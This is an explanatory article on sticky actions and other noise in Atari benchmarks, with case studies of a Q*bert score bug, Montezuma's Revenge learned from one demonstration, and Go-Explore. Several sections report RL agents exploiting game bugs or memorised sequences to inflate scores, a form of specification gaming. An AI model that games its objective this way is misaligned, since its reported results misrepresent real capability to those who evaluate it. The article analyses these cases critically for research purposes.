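Suppose the character is hopping to the edge of the pyramid. If the game still receives the direction of that hop when the character lands, the character will hop again and fall. With sticky actions, the agent can reduce this risk by switching to a no-op while the character is in the air. The old direction then has a 25% chance of lasting at least one more frame, a 6% chance of lasting at least two and a 0.4% chance of lasting at least four, so an agent that switches four frames before the character lands is almost always safe.

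Suppose instead that the game keeps carrying out the old action for a random delay. If the delay is eight frames, choosing a no-op four frames before the danger point does not help, because the old direction is still active when the character lands. Machado and colleagues conclude that random delays make a fall more likely.

The size of this advantage depends on the delays. If the game drew them from the same distribution as sticky-action delays, the old direction would be no more likely to last until the landing. The two methods differ clearly in Q\*bert only when random delays are often longer than the time the agent has to prepare.

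Machado and colleagues say random frame skips are the closest method to sticky actions. Older versions of the ALE games in OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, held each action for a random number of frames. According to the Farama Foundation, this was usually two, three or four frames, with equal probability.

Sticky actions delay individual presses but leave the schedule of a memorised list of actions intact. With random frame skips, each decision lasts an unpredictable time, so the whole schedule drifts. After 100 decisions, the standard deviation of the elapsed time is about eight frames, so a press meant for a particular frame will probably miss it, even though no action is lost.

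The drawback of random frame skips is that every agent must use frame skip and cannot respond to anything that happens while an action lasts. Machado and colleagues also point out that a new action always takes effect at once, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. Random frame skips could therefore be less of an obstacle than sticky actions to exploiting a bug that depends on a single press, if the agent happens to make a decision on the right frame.

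Variable action lengths also complicate discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. Learning agents usually apply the discount once per decision, so if decisions vary in length, the same number of frames can lead to different discounts.

Some more complex environments, such as Minecraft, StarCraft and robots, can be unpredictable because they keep running while the agent communicates with them. Agents cannot easily rely on determinism there, but results may differ between computers, and the environment can become deterministic again if communication is fast enough. Sticky actions avoid these problems because their randomness comes from a specified probability that other researchers can reproduce.

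### Which noise researchers use now

The ALE has enabled sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0, with a stickiness of 0.25. The Farama Foundation encourages researchers to keep this setting and report it clearly. It says the purpose is to separate research on finding a good trajectory from research on training a controller that can cope with disturbances. A memorised sequence may be a good answer to the first problem, but it is misleading to present it as an answer to the second.

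Researchers often use a ready-made version of a game, which sets its own stickiness regardless of the ALE's default. The Farama Foundation lists two standard versions of each game. The one ending in "v5" has a stickiness of 0.25, while the more popular one, ending in "NoFrameskip-v4", has a stickiness of zero.

The version numbers are not much help to newcomers. The "v0" games had a stickiness of 0.25, the "v4" games had none, and the "v5" games returned to 0.25. Before version 0.11, the ALE had 960 registered environments, which differed in noise, frame skip and what the agent observed. Version 0.11 reduced the number to 210, but researchers can still recreate the older environments by specifying the settings.

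Much of the best-known research also predates the recommendation or does not follow it. In 2018, Castro and colleagues compared Dopamine's settings with those used in the published results for DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN. None of the four published set-ups used sticky actions. Castro and colleagues turned them on by default in Dopamine, and they released new results for all four agents, with five runs on each of 60 games.

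Castro and colleagues' results show why old and new scores should not be compared directly. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead of the other agents under the published settings, while IQN took the lead early in training under Dopamine's settings. Sticky actions may have contributed, but the new ranking cannot be attributed to them alone because Castro and colleagues also changed other settings. For example, they ended episodes when the game was over instead of when the agent lost a life.

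A more recent benchmark, Atari 100k, limits an agent's training to what Castro describes as 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames at a frame skip of 4, which is just under two hours of play. The name doesn't specify the stickiness. An agent could do all of this training in the popular "NoFrameskip-v4" games without encountering sticky actions, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the stickiness setting.

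The short training period offers some protection against the crudest memorisation, because two hours allow only about 22 five-minute episodes, far too few for the Brute's trial-and-error search to build a long sequence. But a neural network could still come to rely on screens that recur in the same order, and a limit on practice would not detect this.

Castro suggests that sticky actions work especially well against open-loop solutions when combined with random no-ops. The no-ops vary the starting state, while sticky actions prevent the agent from predicting everything that follows. But researchers have a practical reason to leave sticky actions off. The Farama Foundation warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can reduce an agent's performance, so a new agent tested with it may look worse than an older one whose published score came from the deterministic game.

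## The Q*bert bug that paid off in 8 runs out of 30

An exploit that often fails can still be worth attempting if it earns enough points when it works. In Q\*bert, the player must change the colour of every cube on a pyramid while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained neural networks to play the game in *Back to Basics* (2018), and one network found a bug worth nearly a million points. It exploited the bug successfully in only 8 of 30 test episodes, but its average score was still about 16 times that of the next-best network.

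### A simple evolution strategy

An evolution strategy improves a neural network by making small random changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a basic version from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 copies, called offspring, of the current network and added random noise to all of the roughly 1.7 million weights in each copy. Every offspring played one episode. The program ranked the offspring by score, took a weighted average of the changes that produced the best 50, and added it to the current network.

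The network received four recent frames and chose an action on every fourth frame. It always took the action it rated highest, so its decisions were deterministic. Each episode began with up to 30 no-ops and lasted at most 25,000 decisions, or just under 28 minutes. Losing a life did not end the episode, because the researchers wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. They do not mention sticky actions.

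They trained networks on eight games and compared their method with their own reimplementation of a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI. For each game and method, they trained three networks and tested each one for 30 episodes. The table gives the average Q\*bert scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The training times assume 800 processors.

| Method and training time | Best run | Second run | Third run |
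|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 (0) | 1,400 (0) | 1,250 (0) |
| Basic strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 (0) | 6,625 (0) | 5,850 (0) |
| OpenAI's strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 (0) | 5,075 (0) | 4,300 (0) |
| Basic strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 (433,050) | 16,673 (6) | 5,137 (4,094) |

### Two ways to avoid finishing the level

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe two unusual solutions. In the first, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns points, and the agent keeps repeating this.

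Accounts differ on whether the agent loses a life by jumping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that it loses one but earns enough points to gain another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, says that the game fails to count the death. Players' experience supports the second account. The website Atari Compendium lists a very similar trick, in which Q\*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid with the snake Coily close behind and keeps his life.

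This trick exploits a bug if the game fails to count the death, but it does not need a memorised list of actions, because the agent can see where Coily is and jump at the right moment. One player in an AtariAge forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018) says a version of the trick works every time.

The second solution produced the enormous scores. The agent completes the first level and then hops about, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game does not move on to the next level, but the platforms blink and the agent rapidly gains points until the episode reaches its time limit.

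According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the previous best score was around 24,000. The on-screen score counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times during a successful episode.

### What a successful episode was worth

Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that a successful episode brought in close to a million points and that 22 of the 30 test episodes scored low. They do not list the individual scores, but the average and standard deviation allow a rough estimate. Suppose that all eight successful episodes scored H and all 22 others scored L. Then

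(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050.

These equations give H as about 981,000 and L as about 2,100. The real scores must have varied somewhat within each group, which would make the gap a little smaller. If the low episodes had averaged 6,000, for example, the successful ones would have averaged about 971,000.

The same figures give an estimate of how often the bug must work to be worth attempting. The next-best network from the same method averaged 16,673 points. If p is the success rate, the two networks have equal averages when

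p × 981,000 + (1 − p) × 2,100 = 16,673,

which gives a p of about 1.5%. With failed episodes worth 6,000 points, the break-even rate would be 1.1%, and with failed episodes worth nothing, it would be 1.7%. The bug therefore needed to work in only about 1 or 2 episodes in 100, and it worked in 27.

This estimate depends on how well the agent can play without the bug and on what happens when the bug fails. For an agent that could reliably score 150,000 points by ordinary play, the break-even rate would be about 15%. The network in this experiment scored very little when the bug did not work, but a better agent might notice that the platforms had stopped blinking and play on normally, in which case it would lose little by trying the bug.

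The average can also misrepresent the network's typical performance. More than two-thirds of its episodes scored low, so its median score would probably have been well below that of the network that averaged 16,673.

### Why evolution kept an unreliable trick

The selection method favours occasional large successes even more than the average does. As in the NEAT experiments, one lucky episode counts as much as reliable play. The program also ignores the other 748 offspring, however badly they score.

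If each offspring had a 1.5% chance of triggering the bug, about 12 of the 798 would trigger it and take the top 12 places. Under the weights that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, those 12 would account for 57% of the change to the network. If the chance were just over 6%, offspring that triggered the bug would fill all 50 places.

A network did not need to be reliable to survive this kind of selection, but more reliable networks would still have an advantage because more of their offspring would reach the top 50. Further training might therefore have raised the success rate.

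The noise in the weights did not make the networks reliable either. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Lehman and others that evolution strategies find networks that tolerate small changes to their weights. That work did not settle whether such networks also tolerate changes in the game. In the 2018 experiment, some of the best networks did not. The best Breakout network averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158, and it lost quickly from some starting conditions.

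### How little the no-ops changed

Nine of the 12 Q\*bert entries in the table have a standard deviation of zero, so in each of those tests the network earned the same score in all 30 episodes, despite the random no-ops. The scores for a tenth entry barely vary. Their average of 16,673.3 and standard deviation of 6.2 fit 28 episodes of 16,675 points and two of 16,650.

Among the other games, zero spread was common only in Pong, where it occurred because many networks won every game 21–0. Only three of the 72 entries for the remaining six games have zero spread. The no-ops therefore seem to have randomised Q\*bert much less than most of the other games. This may be because joystick input has no effect for a moment at the start of the game, so a short wait makes no difference, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not investigate this.

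The zero spread is also good evidence that the networks played without sticky actions. With a new random draw on every frame, 30 long episodes would almost never end with identical scores, let alone in nine separate tests.

The no-ops must have mattered to the network that found the bug, though, since nothing else in the set-up should have differed between its episodes. If the emulator was otherwise deterministic, whether the bug worked depended entirely on the starting state. The success rate of 8 in 30 is the share of starts from which it worked, and gives little indication of how often the network would succeed with noise throughout the episode.

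It is also a rough measure of that share. On average, 30 random draws would cover only about 19 of the 31 possible starts, so some of the eight successes may have repeated the same episode.

This may be one of the timing-dependent Q\*bert bugs that Machado and colleagues had mentioned a year earlier. They learned of the bugs through a personal communication from another researcher, Ziyu Wang, and did not describe them.

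### Whether the bug needs exact timing

Atari players provide some evidence about how precise the timing must be. On the forums, they first asked whether the bug was in the game or the emulator. In the thread started by mckafka99, gsampson35 reported triggering it by hand on his own console. He followed the agent's route through the first level, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. If he is right, the bug is in the game.

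Atari Compendium gives a similar account. When players repeated the agent's moves with a slight pause before the first jump, the platforms kept blinking and the score kept rising. Without the pause, a red Coily appeared and the next round began as usual.

People cannot normally time a pause to the exact frame, so the final jump probably works over a range of several frames. The average delay from sticky actions is smaller than the variation in a person's timing, so noise at that jump would probably not prevent the bug. However, neither account gives the number of attempts the players needed, and the earlier moves may require more precision.

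Another player in the thread remembered the same fault from years before. He had triggered it by moving the joystick while the game was adding the end-of-level bonus. It happened often enough for him to recognise it as a bug, but he could never produce it consistently. He thought Coily had to be on the pyramid when the level ended.

In 2020, a poster called ChildOfCv suggested a possible cause in another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), but had not tested it. According to ChildOfCv, the game stores the countdown for the end-of-level bonus right after the list of horizontal positions it uses to draw the falling objects on each row. A separate bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If he does this from just above the bottom row, he ends up on a row that does not exist, and the game writes his position over the countdown. The countdown then never reaches zero, so the level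 never ends.

If the theory is correct, the bug depends partly on things an agent can see, such as whether Coily is just above the bottom row when the level ends. An agent could learn to wait for Coily to reach that position. But the bug also depends on the stage of Coily's movement, which may be harder to judge from the screen.

At a stickiness of 0.25, an agent would complete 14 exactly timed presses 1.8% of the time and 15 presses 1.3% of the time. The break-even rate lies between these two, so trying for the bug would still be worthwhile, compared with a score of 16,673, if it required no more than about 14 exact presses.

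### Later agents with sticky actions

There appears to be no published report of an agent triggering this bug with sticky actions. Later agents have scored well at Q\*bert under that noise, but their results do not show how they earned the points.

*Muesli* (2021), which introduced an agent of the same name, reports that the agent averaged 157,353 with a stickiness of 0.25. The same table gives an average of 85,926 for MuZero, an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. Both averages are far above the human reference score of 13,455 but far below the roughly 981,000 that a successful use of the bug earned. Muesli's average could come from steady ordinary play or from triggering the bug in about one episode in six.

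Sticky actions did not lower the average Q\*bert scores in two papers that tested agents with and without them. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) gives MuZero 62,678 points with no-op starts and 102,129 with sticky actions, although the two scores come from different versions of the agent. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the MEME agent averaged 238,454 points without sticky actions and 328,687 with them, after a billion frames of training in each case. If these agents were using a bug, the noise did not prevent it.

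MEME's results are the most suggestive because they varied so much, with a reported spread of 272,387 points without sticky actions and 257,053 with them. If these figures are standard deviations across the six training runs, the runs must have ended with very different scores. One or two might have found the bug, or some might have learned to play much better than others. Recordings of the highest-scoring episodes would show which, since the blinking pyramid is easy to recognise.

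## Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration: 74,500 points, or 10,000 with sticky actions

The later Q\*bert agents trained separately for each condition, so their scores do not show how an agent that learned without noise performs when noise is added. Salimans and Chen (2018) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Their agent scored 74,500 points in the deterministic version of the game, and the same network averaged 10,000 when they tested it with sticky actions.

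### A game that rarely gives points

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a fortress to a treasure room, collecting keys and jewels on the way. *Submission #6398* (Lobsterzelda, 2019) describes a tool-assisted speed run through the Atari 2600 version. Joe dies if he falls to the ground or is hit once by a monster, lava or a laser gate. He then returns to where he entered the room. Two locked doors block the way to the treasure room on each level, and the player must find keys for both.

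The first room alone defeats most learning agents. Popular Science quotes researchers at the AI company DeepMind, who explain that the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open a door. It earns nothing until it reaches the key. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting there as a product:

p(first key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(over skull) × p(up ladder 3).

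If each part had a 1 in 10 chance of success, an agent playing at random would reach the key once in 100,000 tries. In the real game, according to Salimans and Chen, random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps, which is more than nine hours of play if each step lasts four frames.

An ordinary learning agent can't improve until it receives some rewards. GamesBeat reports that in 2015, DQN scored 0% of the human average of 4,700 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

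### Learning the end of the game first

Salimans and Chen avoided most of this search by starting the agent close to a reward. They recorded one successful play of the game, which gave them a series of states the emulator could restore. Their method, which later researchers call the backward algorithm, trains the agent on the end of the recording first and works back towards the beginning.

The program restores a state near the end of the demonstration, and the agent plays on from there, choosing its own actions. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program also compares the agent's score with what the demonstrator earned from the same point. If the attempt starts at step τ, it succeeds when

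Σ rₜ ≥ Σ dₜ, with both sums running from step τ to the end,

where r is the agent's reward on each step and d is the demonstrator's. Once at least 20% of attempts succeed, the program moves the starting point a little earlier. It repeats this until the agent starts from the beginning of the game and no longer needs the demonstration.

In the first room, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and only has to jump. Next it starts halfway up the ladder that leads to the key, then in front of the skull, and then on the rope. At each stage it has already learned to play most of what follows, so it only has to learn a short new stretch.

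Salimans and Chen ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel. Each copy started from a step chosen at random from a small range ending at the current starting point. The network used information from recent screens, so before each attempt the program fed it the few demonstration steps that came just before the start, but did not train it on them.

Other researchers had already tried starting episodes from states in a demonstration, but without moving the start back gradually. Salimans and Chen found that moving it back gradually was vital. They also had to adjust the pace to the agent's progress, because a fixed schedule did not give good results on difficult games.

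The agent learns from the game score, so it can leave the demonstrated route whenever another route earns as much or more. This lets it improve on a mediocre demonstration, but also exploit a bug that the demonstrator never used.

The 20% threshold is also lenient. If the agent can match the demonstrator only with a trick that fails four times out of five, the program will still move the starting point back. PPO continues to favour more reliable versions of the trick, but the agent can progress before it has learned one.

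### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

Salimans and Chen used a toy problem called the blind cliff walk to show how much the backward algorithm reduces searching. The agent must take N steps along a cliff. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and nothing the agent learns about one step helps it with another.

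An agent that starts from the beginning and guesses has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of crossing on any attempt. Attempts last about two steps on average, so the first reward takes about 2 × 2ᴺ steps.

With a demonstration, the agent starts one step from the end. It guesses wrong once on average, then guesses right and receives the reward. Now it starts two steps from the end, where it again has one unknown action to find, followed by one it already knows. When it starts k steps from the end, it wastes about one step on a wrong guess and then takes k steps to reach the reward. If the agent learns each action from a single success, the total is

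(1 + 1) + (1 + 2) + … + (1 + N) = N + N(N + 1)/2.

For large N, this grows in proportion to N².

| Steps along the cliff | Guessing from the start | Working back from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2,000 steps | 65 steps |
| 20 | about 2.1 million steps | 230 steps |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion steps | 495 steps |

Real learning methods usually need more than one success, so their totals are higher. Salimans and Chen measured how many steps a standard method needed to solve the problem with 95% probability, averaging over 20 runs. That number grew exponentially when the agent started from the beginning and quadratically when it worked backwards.

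An earlier OpenAI blog post, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), says that the time is linear in N rather than quadratic. The two accounts may refer to different quantities. The number of new actions to learn grows linearly, but each attempt from further back also takes longer to play.

The cliff walk tests search but provides no evidence about noise. The agent memorises one action for each state, and a single wrong step ends the attempt, so it never has to recover from a disturbance.

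### A score of 74,500

Salimans and Chen recorded the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration themselves. They were novices at the game, so they used a tool that let them reverse time and correct their mistakes. The finished demonstration contains about 15 minutes of play and scores 71,500 points. They note that expert players have reported scores more than ten times as high without such tools.

The backward algorithm made the problem feasible, but training still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. It used about 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play at 60 frames per second.

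The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes. Much of its play followed the demonstration, but it picked up more jewels. The best earlier result in Salimans and Chen's comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned with the help of YouTube videos. They caution that researchers had no standard way of testing agents on this game and added different amounts of noise.

This result also came from one successful training run. The notes that accompany the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), describe the algorithm as "still fragile". Some runs on Montezuma's Revenge never reached a good solution, and the successful run needed a restart from a saved copy halfway through. Salimans and Chen could not get the full method to work on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

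### The same network with noise

Salimans and Chen then disturbed the trained network in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 74,500 in the reported game |
| 0 to 30 random no-ops at the start | At least 71,500 in most episodes |
| Sticky actions with a stickiness of 0.25 | 10,000 on average |
| Random actions with a probability of 1% | 8,400 on average |

The first row gives a single score, while the last two give averages. But most episodes with no-ops matched the demonstration, so 74,500 does not seem to have been a rare success. The average score was 87% lower than that with sticky actions and 89% lower with random actions. Salimans and Chen do not report the number of episodes or the spread of the scores, so the difference between 10,000 and 8,400 may be due to chance.

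The result with no-ops is good evidence that the network was not just replaying a fixed list of actions. A delay at the start changes where the monsters are and when the laser gates open, and the network usually handled these changes.

The agent had some practice at handling deviations from the demonstration, because it used a different frame skip and chose its actions partly at random, so it could rarely reproduce the demonstrator's exact states. It had to treat similar situations alike to make any progress. Its choices were only slightly random by the end of training, and Salimans and Chen obtained the 74,500 score with that randomness still present.

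Sticky actions caused larger and more frequent disturbances. If the agent changes its action every half second, it makes 1,440 changes in 12 minutes. At a stickiness of 0.25, about 360 of those would take effect at least one frame late, 90 at least two frames late and 22 at least three. Falls are fatal in this game, so a late jump at the edge of a platform can lose a life. Random actions at 1% would be rarer but could be worse. If the agent makes a decision every four frames, about 108 of its decisions in 12 minutes would be random, and any of them might send Joe off a ledge.

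A network that reacts to the screen can still play well only near the route it trained on. The training episodes all began from states in one demonstration, so the agent practised that route and the nearby states it reached through small variations. If noise makes it miss a key or leave a room by the wrong exit, it may face a situation it has never practised.

Small losses of reliability also add up over a long game. Suppose an episode has 100 dangerous moments in a row and ends at the first mistake. An agent that survives each moment 99.3% of the time gets through all 100 in about half of its episodes and clears about 72 on average. If noise lowers the survival rate to 95%, the agent gets through all 100 in fewer than 1 episode in 100 and clears about 19 on average. Spare lives weaken this effect in the real game, but it probably still explains much of the lost score.

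The agent differs from the Brute, which scored close to random play with sticky actions. A random player rarely scores at all in Montezuma's Revenge, while this agent still averaged more than twice the human average reported by GamesBeat. OpenAI calls it "reasonably robust", but Salimans and Chen say it does not yet generalise as well as a human player. They also noticed that noise lowers human scores significantly, though by less, so part of the agent's drop comes from the game becoming harder.

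They believed the two averages under noise were still better than any previously published results. This claim can only refer to results under similar noise, because the agents that scored 29,384 and 41,098 in their own comparison had faced much less noise.

Salimans and Chen added sticky actions only after training, so the test does not show how well the backward algorithm works when the agent trains with them from the start. *Go-Explore* later adapted the algorithm to train agents under noise. More noise in training would probably have made this run harder to complete. Salimans and Chen had to tune the agent's randomness carefully, because too much caused too many mistakes over a full game and too little stopped the agent from learning.

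### The key that comes back

The agent also did something the demonstrators had not thought of. Partway through the game, a key that had disappeared came back, and the agent used it to continue by a different route.

An extra key is valuable mainly because it saves the player a trip. Lobsterzelda explains that each level has three keys besides the one in the first room, and a player needs only two of them to reach the treasure room. Much of the planning in a fast run goes into choosing which two to collect and in what order, and a key that reappears adds another option.

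It probably contributed little to the score directly. The agent beat the demonstration by 3,000 points, which Salimans and Chen attribute to the additional jewels. The manual for other home versions of the game, which *Strange Texts*' page *Montezuma's Revenge* (2018) reproduces, lists a jewel at 1,000 points and a key at 50.

According to the notes with OpenAI's code, the key comes back because of "a flaw in the emulator", which the agent learned to exploit. In the paper, OpenAI researchers Salimans and Chen instead call the key's return "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and say it happened because enough time had passed. They do not say why the explanation changed.

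The first description is repeated more widely than the evidence justifies. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of AI systems that satisfy the literal objective without doing what their designers intended, includes the key as an emulator flaw. A bracketed note says it may be an intentional feature of the game. If it is, the entry is an odd one, because *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, says "specification gaming" refers particularly to "behaviors that are clearly hacks".

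The manual does not settle whether the key's return is a bug. According to the manual, a key stays in the player's inventory until used. It does not mention keys returning, but it was written for other versions and may not describe everything in the game. A better check would be to wait for the key to return on an original console. If it did, the emulator would not be the cause, although the game's programmer might still have made a mistake. Until someone establishes that there is a fault, it is premature to call the agent's behaviour a bug exploit.

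Whatever the cause, collecting the key does not appear to require exact timing. If it returns after a certain period and then stays on the screen, an agent can see it and pick it up a few frames early or late. Sticky actions would then do little to prevent the trick itself.

Sticky actions could easily prevent the agent from reaching the point where the key returns. That happens nearly nine minutes into a game of about twelve, at 4 minutes 25 seconds in a video that runs at double speed. An agent that averages 10,000 points probably loses most of its games before then, so the low average is almost no evidence of whether it could still use the key under noise. Salimans and Chen report no separate test. They could have tested this by restoring the game to shortly before the key returns, turning on sticky actions and counting how often the agent picked it up.

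## Go-Explore: solve the deterministic game first, then train against noise

Salimans and Chen used a recording of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge and added sticky actions only after training. Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, produces its own recordings in an exploration phase. It then uses them to train a neural network under noise in a robustification phase.

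### Searching the deterministic game

Many learning agents explore by mixing random actions into what they have already learned, which makes distant places hard to reach again. Suppose an agent needs 500 correct actions in a row to get back to a promising room, and it replaces 1% of its actions with random ones. If every random action is a mistake, it gets back in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. In *Go-Explore*, the Uber team calls this problem derailment. Their agent returns to the room without any random actions and explores only after arriving.

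Go-Explore keeps an archive of different situations, called cells. In the simplest version, it shrinks each screen to a greyscale picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and screens that look the same after shrinking belong to the same cell. For each cell, the archive holds a saved emulator state, the score so far and the list of actions that led there from the start of the game.

In each round, the program picks a cell, usually favouring those it has rarely visited, and restores the saved state. It then acts at random for 100 decisions, or just under seven seconds of play. At each decision it has a 95% chance of repeating its previous action, so the character tends to keep moving in one direction. This repetition resembles sticky actions, but it is part of the search, not noise in the game. The program records its actions so it can reproduce the result exactly.

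When the program reaches a new cell, it adds the cell to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in less time, it replaces the stored trajectory. This rule does not account for how easily a trajectory could go wrong. A jump that clears an enemy by one pixel counts as much as one that clears it easily, and a risky shortcut replaces a safe but slower detour that earns the same score.

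Restoring saved states greatly reduces the number of game frames the search needs. Runs that finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took 640 million frames on average to do so. The same search would have taken about 33 billion frames if the program had replayed each list of actions from the start. The exploration phase doesn't use a neural network.

The team also tested a version with domain knowledge, meaning facts about the game supplied by a person. In Montezuma's Revenge, the cells recorded the character's position, room, level and keys. In Pitfall, an adventure game with 255 rooms, they recorded the position and room. Only the search used this information, and the networks the team trained afterwards received only the screen image.

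Without domain knowledge, the search finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs and averaged 57,439 points. With domain knowledge, it averaged 148,220 points and about nine levels. In Pitfall, the search found no points without domain knowledge and averaged 70,264 with it. All these scores come from replaying lists of actions in a deterministic game, so on their own those lists are replay exploits.

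### Training a network to withstand noise

For robustification, the Uber team used Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm with several settings changed. The algorithm starts the agent near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point earlier as the agent succeeds.

| Setting | Salimans and Chen | Go-Explore in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | One, recorded by a person | Ten from the search (four for Pitfall) |
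| Noise in the game during training | None | Random no-ops and sticky actions |
| Share of attempts that must match the demonstration | 20% | 10% |

Before each attempt, the program picks one of the demonstrations at random. It tracks a separate starting point and success rate for each one, so it can move quickly back along an easy demonstration while it is still stuck on a hard one. Training succeeds once any demonstration's starting point is close to the beginning of the game.

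Sticky actions apply throughout every attempt. The program adds no-ops only to attempts that begin at the start of the game, because that is where no-ops occur in testing.

The lower threshold suits training under noise because even a capable agent will fail more often. The team found that its settings seemed to work better than the originals but did not experiment with them extensively.

As before, the agent can leave the demonstrated route. PPO also gives slightly less weight to later rewards, which encourages the agent to collect points sooner. The Uber team saw networks drop unnecessary moves, such as visiting a dead end and coming back.

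This freedom is limited because, to save time, the program stops an attempt if its score is lower than the demonstration's score was 50 steps earlier. If each step is one decision at a frame skip of 4, 50 steps last just over three seconds. An agent can therefore take a different route only if it scores almost as soon as the demonstration did, or if it has already built up a lead.

This rule caused trouble in Pitfall, where some mistakes lose points. An agent that lost a point early in its attempt would fall behind the demonstration's earlier score, even if the demonstration lost the same point at the same moment. The program would then stop an attempt that was following the demonstration perfectly. The team fixed this by letting the agent fall up to 250 points behind.

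In Montezuma's Revenge, for the version with domain knowledge, the team ended each demonstration after the third level, but the trained networks completed an average of 49.7 levels. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, but events such as the opening of laser gates happen at different times. A memorised list of actions would have failed when the timing changed, so the networks must have been responding to the screen.

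One network did much better when the team removed the usual time limit. In its best run, it completed 1,441 levels and scored 18,003,200 points in the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play.

### Choosing which network to report

A network can get worse after it has learned to play well, so the last network of a training run is not always the best. The Uber team therefore saved a copy, or checkpoint, about every 13 million game frames. At the end of each run, it tested 10 to 50 checkpoints chosen at random from those whose starting point had moved back the furthest.

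Each test included at least five episodes with sticky actions for every number of no-ops from 0 to 30, or at least 155 episodes in total. The team averaged the scores for each number of no-ops and then averaged those 31 results, so an unusually easy starting state could not dominate the score just because it came up often.

The team then retested the best checkpoint and reported only the new score. The retest matters because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose 50 checkpoints are equally good, with a true average of 40,000 points, and each test result has a standard error of 2,000. The best of the 50 results would typically be about 44,500, but retesting that checkpoint would give about 40,000.

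Retesting removes this luck, but the reported score is still for the best network found in a run, not a typical checkpoint.

### What sticky actions cost and what retraining recovered

The original announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), gave scores for networks that the team had trained and tested with random no-ops but no sticky actions. After criticism, the team tested the same networks with sticky actions, then repeated the robustification with sticky actions. The table gives the average scores at each stage and those from the 2019 paper.

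| Training and testing | Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with no-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | Just over 21,000 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Retrained and tested with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2019 paper, trained and tested with both | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |

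The announcement's update of 3 December 2018 swaps the first two scores in the second row, giving 19,540 for the networks with domain knowledge. This is apparently a mistake, because it would mean that the networks without domain knowledge doubled their score when the team added noise that was absent from their training.

Sticky actions reduced the networks' scores by 45% in Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, by 85% with it, and by about 78% in Pitfall. Salimans and Chen's network had lost 87% of its score. Training with no-ops did not prepare the networks for noise that continues throughout the game.

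The networks that had played the longest games had the largest loss, which is consistent with small risks adding up over a game. With no-ops, those networks completed 29 levels on average and earned about 16,000 points per level. At that rate, 72,543 points correspond to about four and a half levels. If a network has the same chance p of completing each level and stops at its first failure, it completes p/(1 − p) levels on average. An average of 29 levels then requires a p of about 97%, and an average of 4.5 requires about 82%. In this simplified model, which ignores spare lives and time limits, a moderate loss of reliability on each level is enough to remove most of the score.

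Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost score in Pitfall and in Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, it recovered about half of the loss, and the retrained networks scored 60% of the original score. By the same calculation, they completed each level about 95% of the time. Lehman and colleagues said that the scores could still rise a little with more training.

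The difference between the second and third rows is the best evidence that robustification works. The game and the kind of noise were the same, but networks trained with sticky actions scored 1.7 to 4.4 times as much as networks trained without them.

The further rise in the 2019 paper is harder to explain, because the team had changed several things. For the version without domain knowledge, it used ten demonstrations instead of four. In Pitfall, the demonstrations averaged about 35,800 points, while those used for the announcement had scored just over 21,000. The agents' average scores are also uncertain. The average of 666,474 came from five training runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 461,016 to 915,557.

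Some networks learned skills that worked far beyond the recorded route. One Pitfall network reached 64,616 points under sticky actions in its best episode, although its demonstration had scored 22,505. In the 2019 paper, the Pitfall networks averaged 59,494 points, and their best demonstration scored 45,643. The team considered this difference too large to come from small improvements along the same route.

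### One demonstration or ten

In Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, only 40% of robustification attempts succeeded when the network had a single demonstration to learn from. With ten demonstrations, all five training runs succeeded.

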